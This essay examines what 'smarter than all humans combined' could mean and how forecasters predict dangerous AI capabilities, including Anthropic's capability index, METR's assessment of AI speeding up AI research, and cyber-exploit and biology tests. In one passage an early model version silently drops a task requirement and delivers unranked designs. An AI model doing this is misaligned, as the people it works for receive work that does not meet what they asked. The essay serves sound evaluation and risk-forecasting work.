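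An AI that outperformed every individual person might still lose to a group whose members know different things. But a company can run many copies of an AI. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Five million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking per hour as 500 million people. That is far more than the 9 million or so full-time-equivalent researchers whom UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018, but only a sixteenth of humanity. Such a system could therefore do more research than all human scientists combined, even though it would do less thinking than all humans combined.

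### Beating humanity as a team

"All of humanity collectively" suggests a contest between an AI and an organised human side. To run one, somebody has to choose a goal, a time limit, each side's resources and how the people will work together. That last choice can change who wins.

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played such a contest in 1999 against a team that anyone with an internet connection could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Four young chess players recommended moves, and the team discussed them on a public message board and played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

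The game shows that one person can beat tens of thousands of people working together, even when they have expert advice and plenty of time, but it doesn't show that Kasparov had more chess ability than all of them combined. The team might have done better if its strongest players had chosen the moves, or if Kasparov hadn't been able to read its discussions. The team still played far better than a typical member would have alone, and Kasparov said the game had taken more effort than any other he had played.

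A chess program would now do better than Kasparov did. The best programs beat the strongest grandmasters so easily that a committee of people without computers would probably have no chance either. So AI is already better at chess than all humans combined, on almost any way of combining them, but we have learned very little from this about when it will be better at anything else.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more impressive case. Bernhard Riemann proposed this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step,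 and the Lean community certified it the next day.

The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, saw the proof as the beginning of a major change. The proof shows that a person and an AI together can do something the world's mathematicians had not managed in 167 years. That is strong evidence that AI has greatly extended what people can achieve in mathematics, but weaker evidence that AI alone is smarter than humanity, for several reasons.

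Claude had help with the result described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, and only later, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We can't tell from the result how far either would have got without the other.

Claude had also learned from the work of earlier mathematicians, so they contributed to the proof even though they hadn't found it themselves. They worked on the problem in different centuries, mostly alone or in small groups, and most of them spent most of their time on other things. If governments had paid 10,000 mathematicians to work on nothing else for twenty years, those mathematicians might have found a proof.

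The choice of problem matters too. The Riemann hypothesis was famous because people had failed to prove it, so any success by an AI would look like a victory over all of them. A fair contest would also include problems that people have solved and AI hasn't. Researchers could give the same new problems to an AI working without human help and a large team of mathematicians working without AI, and set a budget for each side in advance.

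Other goals would favour people for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Amodei's essay points out that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow and clinical trials to finish. If the goal were to cure a disease, the side with more laboratories might win even if its opponent were much smarter.

### Doing more than half of all cognitive work

Comparing work is more practical, because people already measure it in hours and money, both of which can be added together. AI could do more than half of the world's cognitive work without being better than the best person at anything, as long as it was good enough and cheap enough.

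Whether it had passed half would depend on the unit. In Epoch AI's example, a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 would do for $1 to $10. Suppose people do 100 million hours of cognitive work at $100 an hour, and AI then takes over half of it at a tenth of the price. AI does 50% of the work but receives 9% of the spending, because its half costs $500 million and the human half costs $5 billion. If the low price leads customers to order ten times as much of the work that AI does, its share rises to 91% of the work and 50% of the spending, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

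The current share is hard to measure, and most of the evidence is indirect. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could do, while the world's human workforce is hundreds of times larger. That estimate dates from GPT-5, though, and the capacity to run AI agents has since grown by 4.6 times in one year, according to Epoch AI.

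In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Some researchers may use AI without saying so, and an acknowledgement doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. But these figures suggest that people were still doing most of the work in mathematics in August, and that this was changing fast.

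### Why the dates can differ

These milestones could arrive in almost any order. Suppose a company builds a model that is better than the best person at every task but needs an entire data centre to run one copy. It would meet the standard in the *Statement on Superintelligence* while doing a tiny fraction of the world's work. Another company might sell a cheap model that handles most office work as well as an average employee. That model could do more than half of all cognitive work while experts in every field still outperformed it.

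An AI could also beat organised humanity at an important task, such as breaking into computer networks, and still be worse than a child at another. Or it could have more computing power than eight billion brains and use it badly.

AI might never reach some of the milestones. It might never do half of all cognitive work if governments limited the number of chips, or if people insisted on having human teachers, judges and doctors. It might never beat the best person at every task if some tasks depend on knowledge that people don't write down, or on being human, which is the exception Musk makes. And a contest between AI and all of humanity couldn't take place unless humanity organised itself first, which it has never done.

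### A gap that numbers can't close

"Smarter than all humans combined" could mean that AI will be so far ahead that people can't make up the difference by working together. People use "combined" this way when they say that an army is stronger than all its rivals combined, meaning that an alliance wouldn't save the rivals. This reading is the best defence of the phrase because it doesn't require adding up everyone's intelligence.

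Musk's July interview supports this interpretation, because he compared the future gap between AI and people to the gap between people and chimpanzees. Nobody needs to measure a chimpanzee's intelligence to know that a billion chimpanzees couldn't design a rocket. That is true whether they vote, divide the job or follow their cleverest member. It also doesn't require people to be better at everything, since chimpanzees are better at climbing trees.

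The claim that AI is smarter than all humans combined can be tested without a scale of intelligence. It means that AI can do some important tasks that people without AI can't, however many take part and however they organise themselves. Chess would qualify if it were important enough. Proving the Riemann hypothesis might not, since a large, well-funded team of mathematicians might eventually have done it.

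The comparison with chimpanzees is complicated because people didn't get so far ahead as individuals. A person who grew up alone in a forest couldn't design a rocket either. Engineers can because they use mathematics, materials and methods that millions of other people developed over centuries. Much of the gap between the two species is therefore in what their groups can build up and pass on, and current AI has learned from what people have built up. The relevant comparison may be between many AI systems that share what they learn and many people who do the same, with both groups starting from existing knowledge.

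This defence justifies the phrase as a description of a large gap in power, but it doesn't justify Musk's dates for it. A gap can widen for years without there being a particular day when it becomes too large to close. Anyone forecasting a date has to name a task. They could predict, for example, that by the end of 2031 an AI without human guidance will solve more of a list of open mathematical problems than 1,000 mathematicians without AI can solve in a year.

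## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from one score or from several

Forecasters have to specify which dangerous capability they are predicting, such as writing working attacks on a web browser or helping someone make a biological weapon. They can extrapolate a general score and estimate the dangerous skill from it, or test the skill directly. AI developers have used both methods to make decisions, and in 2026 the two sometimes produced different results for the same model.

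### Predicting a skill from general capability

The main argument for forecasting from one score is that it provides more data. Hundreds of models have general scores, but they may all still lack a particular dangerous skill. If every model fails a test of that skill, the results show no trend to extrapolate.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used general capability to fill this gap. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computing power that went into training it. Researchers usually fit one by training models of many sizes, which is expensive. Ruan instead compared about 100 publicly available models from several families, where a family is one developer's set of similar models. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

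capability = a + b × log(training compute)

score on a skill = σ(w × capability − d)

Each family has its own a and b, because some developers get more capability from the same computing power. The values of w and d depend on the skill and are the same for every family. Ruan described capability with a few numbers, but the method works the same way with one.

The second formula can predict skills that seem to appear suddenly. If w is 2 and d is 10, models with capabilities of 3, 4, 5 and 6 score 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, even though the score seems to leap. Ruan found that several such skills followed a smooth S-shaped curve that can be predicted from small models. Simpler benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

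These predictions are least certain when a model still rarely succeeds, which is when a warning would be most useful. A model that solves 2 out of 100 problems could have a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. In the example, that range covers 1.7 units of capability, almost as much as the gap between scores of 12% and 88%.

General capability seems to be related to some hazards. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that about half of AI safety benchmarks closely track general capability and training compute. It also found a significant negative correlation between capability and scores on measures of weaponisation risk. Higher scores on safety benchmarks are meant to indicate safer models, so more capable models tended to be more hazardous.

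That is a good reason to test the most capable models first, but even a strong correlation allows large prediction errors. If general capability correlated with a hazard score at 0.9, predictions would still typically miss by 44% of the hazard score's standard deviation. Some of the correlation would also come from later models being better at everything.

### A single score in a risk decision

Anthropic has used a single score to assess the risk that AI will speed up research so much that it threatens international security or upsets the global balance of power. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained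 rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) introduced the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). It applies the ECI's formula to about 300 models, most from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with public ECI values.

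To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier part of its AECI trend and another to the later part, then divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. Anthropic tried three dates for the break, each the release date of an earlier model, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

A single strong model can produce a range that wide, because the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one depends on when the break is assumed to have happened, even if the model's score stays the same. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of that trend. If the break came six months before Mythos Preview, the later slope is 13.6 + 5.8/0.5 = 25.2 points a year, for a ratio of 1.9. If it came two months before, the later slope is 48.4 and the ratio is 3.6.

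Anthropic treats the ratio mainly as a way to rule out acceleration. If capabilities aren't advancing faster, AI can't be making them advance faster. Since the ratio did show an acceleration, Anthropic had to look for the cause elsewhere, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

- The researchers responsible for the gains it could identify said that AI had given them little help.
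- Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview had come from earlier models, so the slope said nothing about what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic thought was too little to double overall progress.
- Several early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated.

None of this evidence is a capability score, and outsiders can't check most of it. The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic kept the details secret. Its staff surveys have also been small. In a separate survey, one of 18 respondents said Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research.

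### Back to the trend, then above it

The next two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, fit the old trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. These results are weak evidence for some readers' conclusion that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research, because Opus models belong to a smaller class than Mythos models, and a new model takes time to affect the development of others.

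But Anthropic's method would have excluded these results even if they had been strong evidence. The slope ratio includes only models that beat all earlier ones, so Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could not lower it. If measurement error makes one model look too good, that model stays in the calculation, while later models that score lower are excluded.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the model an AECI of 162.1, the first Opus result above the trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further acceleration. Later estimates of the speed-up were above 1 but below most of April's range. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that one for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7.

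### METR's estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an outside assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

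METR's AECI data included models that Anthropic had not released. The Korean summary *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026) reports that the yearly gain rose from 15 to 29 points after October 2025, a slope ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the uncertainty in the ratio's logarithm follows a bell curve, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is roughly 40%.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier values were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

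The result also depends on the choice of curve, as it does for any capability index. That choice can make two equal gains appear to differ by a factor of about 1.5, which might explain a ratio of 1.4 but probably not one of 1.9.

METR had better evidence than the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it allocated its computing power, according to the Korean summary.

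The assessment also showed that being just below a threshold means little. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document said it was plausible that the company had passed that factor overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, a figure that no available measurement could distinguish from 2.

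METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

### What caused the acceleration

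METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. An index can't identify the cause of the acceleration because it only measures how fast scores rise.

A larger class of model might explain part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. Progress still accelerates under that fit, but by less.

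*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread, offers a more serious alternative, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic may both have had the same single speed-up from training models to reason, with Anthropic's coming a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration.

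This would explain the lower ratio across all developers, because the industry had already sped up. It conflicts with METR's attribution to AI, but the evidence for that attribution is secret. If the cause was a one-off change in training, the AECI should keep rising in a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI keeps improving AI research, the line should bend upwards again, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

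How much faster researchers would have to work is also in dispute. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

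In April, Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the fourfold one its staff reported, or about 40-fold. A simple formula shows how much the two views differ:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in labour)^e

Anthropic's figures imply that e is about 0.19, and Cotra's imply 0.32 to 0.5. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate a 12-fold gain. With that gain, AI progress would be 1.6 times as fast using Anthropic's April value of e, and 2.2 to 3.5 times as fast using Cotra's. Cotra adds that the required gain grows over time, because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner.

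Experiments can measure the labour term without relying on people's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group was 1.8 times as fast, taking about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. This pilot covered only one task, and it compared the two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

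In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold. On 10 November, it stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based that judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, and it is a sensible way to use an uncertain number, because a company that waited until it was sure the ratio had passed 2 would lose much of the benefit of an early warning.

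### Equal scores, different dangers

A general index is suited to measuring how fast AI is advancing overall, but it can miss large differences between models in a particular dangerous capability. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have almost the same AECI, 162.1 and 161.3, each with an uncertainty of several points. Yet Anthropic found Opus 5 substantially worse at exploiting software flaws. A forecast based only on the AECI would have rated the two as equally dangerous.

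The gap was easier to see in two tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off. In one, the model had to reproduce known flaws from a description. In the other, it had to turn crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control.

| Model | Known flaws reproduced | Attempts that produced a full Firefox exploit |
|---|---|---|
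| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 70.8% |

These results don't by themselves rule out a single underlying ability, because a small gain on an easy test can go with a large gain on a hard one. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the log-odds rose by 0.31 on the first test and by 2.07, or 6.6 times as much, on the second. Mythos Preview's log-odds on the first test are 0.28 above those of Opus 4.8. Multiplying this gain by 6.6 predicts a full exploit in 38% of Mythos Preview's attempts. The predicted jump is large, as the actual one was, but only about half the size.

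Cyber skill also mattered more than the AECI in Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic withheld it largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and instead gave selected partners access for defensive work. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model.

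Even a separate score for each field can fail to predict how well a model does a longer task in that field. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. On the first attempt, it dropped the requirement to bind to only one of the two proteins and produced 17 unranked designs. It spent the second attempt checking its own work and produced nothing.

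Three runs are too few to measure the difference between the models. They still revealed a weakness that short biology questions had not, and Anthropic counted them as evidence that Opus 5 was the less capable model for developing new weapons.

### When a harm requires every step

Averages are especially misleading when causing harm requires several steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, and one system's chances of completing them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while another system has a 0.7 chance at every step. Both average 0.7. If the steps are independent, the first system completes the attack 7% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and the second 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

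The same rise in the average can also have different effects. If the uneven system's weakest step improves from 0.1 to 0.4, its average rises to 0.775 and its chance of completing the attack quadruples to 29%. If the even system improves to 0.775 at every step, its chance rises only from 24% to 36%. A forecaster who follows only the average would not know which increase to expect.

Which system is more dangerous may also depend on who uses it. If a skilled person can do the fourth step with a 0.9 chance of success, the uneven system and that person complete the attack 66% of the time. With the same help, the even system completes it 31% of the time. An AI with one serious weakness may therefore be fairly safe when used by a novice but dangerous when used by a specialist who can do the step it is weak at, even if that specialist lacks the other three skills.

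### A threshold for each danger

Safety policies therefore treat dangers separately. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

The threshold for AI research is either the dramatic acceleration that the AECI helps measure or the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic assesses cyber skill separately. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set separate levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.

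A separate threshold for each danger requires much more data. Opus 5's AECI is based on 40 benchmarks and has a 95% interval about 9 points wide. If every benchmark were equally informative, with independent errors, a score based on four benchmarks for one danger would have an interval about 29 points wide, which equals two years of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Opus 5 beat the highest human standard on all but two of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks. Failing those tasks used to show that a model was below the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that a model has crossed it. Anthropic now relies more on its own experience of working with the model.

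Using more tests also produces more false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of 12 independent tests, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one. To bring this down to 5%, the evaluator has to cut each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.4%. Stricter tests also miss more real dangers. If a model is truly two standard errors above the safe level on one danger, the chance that the relevant test detects it falls from 64% to 26%.

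Anthropic accepts some false alarms where a mistake could be catastrophic. It can't say with full confidence whether Opus 5 crosses the lower weapons threshold, so it applies the protections as if the model did. In cybersecurity, restrictions also hinder defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. Anthropic therefore lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, and lets security professionals apply for exemptions.

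### What tests of one copy can miss

A model that fails a test may succeed when someone runs many copies of it. In the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no full exploit in 250 attempts, but that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, 400 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one exploit, which an attacker could identify by checking whether each one works.

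The attempts might not be independent. If Sonnet 4.6 lacks an idea that every exploit needs, all 400 copies will fail. An evaluator can test for independence by increasing the number of attempts and checking whether the chance of at least one success rises as quickly as the formula predicts.

Copies can also divide up a task, though researchers have found mixed results for teams of agents. Testing whether one copy can replace one employee is therefore a poor guide to what thousands could do for a company's research. In its review of the February risk report, METR made the related criticism that the report had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

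### Forecasting with both kinds of score

A general index is useful for estimating when a danger might arrive, and separate tests can then correct that estimate for a particular danger. One procedure that combines them has five steps:

1. Define the harm as a task with a clear result, and list the steps it requires. State who is using the AI, which tools and safeguards it has, and how many attempts it gets.
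2. Use past models to relate each step's success rate to the general index, then extrapolate the index to get a range of dates.
3. Test current models on each step, and adjust the forecast for any step on which they do better or worse than the index predicts.
4. Combine the steps according to how the task works. Multiply the chances if every step is necessary and independent, allow for steps that a person could do, and allow for repeated attempts.
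5. Set an alarm level well below the threshold. When the forecast reaches it, test the whole task, with as many copies as a real attacker or company could run.

Suppose an attack consists of finding a flaw and exploiting it, and the best model has an index value of 160. In the ECI's formula, finding the flaw has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and exploiting it has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.) The formula predicts success rates of 73% and 27%, so the model should complete the attack 20% of the time. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the chance will reach 50% in about six months, when the index is at 167.

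The evaluators then test the model. It finds vulnerabilities as often as predicted but exploits them 45% of the time, not 27%, so the current chance of a complete attack is 33%. If later models keep the same log-odds advantage at exploiting, that chance will reach 50% in about three months. If the advantage is specific to this model, reaching 50% will still take six months. A developer that needs four months to build safeguards should start now.

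Before each new model arrives, forecasters should write down both the prediction from the index and the adjusted one, then compare them with the results. If the adjusted predictions are no more accurate after several releases, the extra tests are not improving the forecast. If they are clearly more accurate for cyberattacks but not for biology, forecasters should pay for full-length biology tasks next, because the existing biology questions may be missing the skills that matter.
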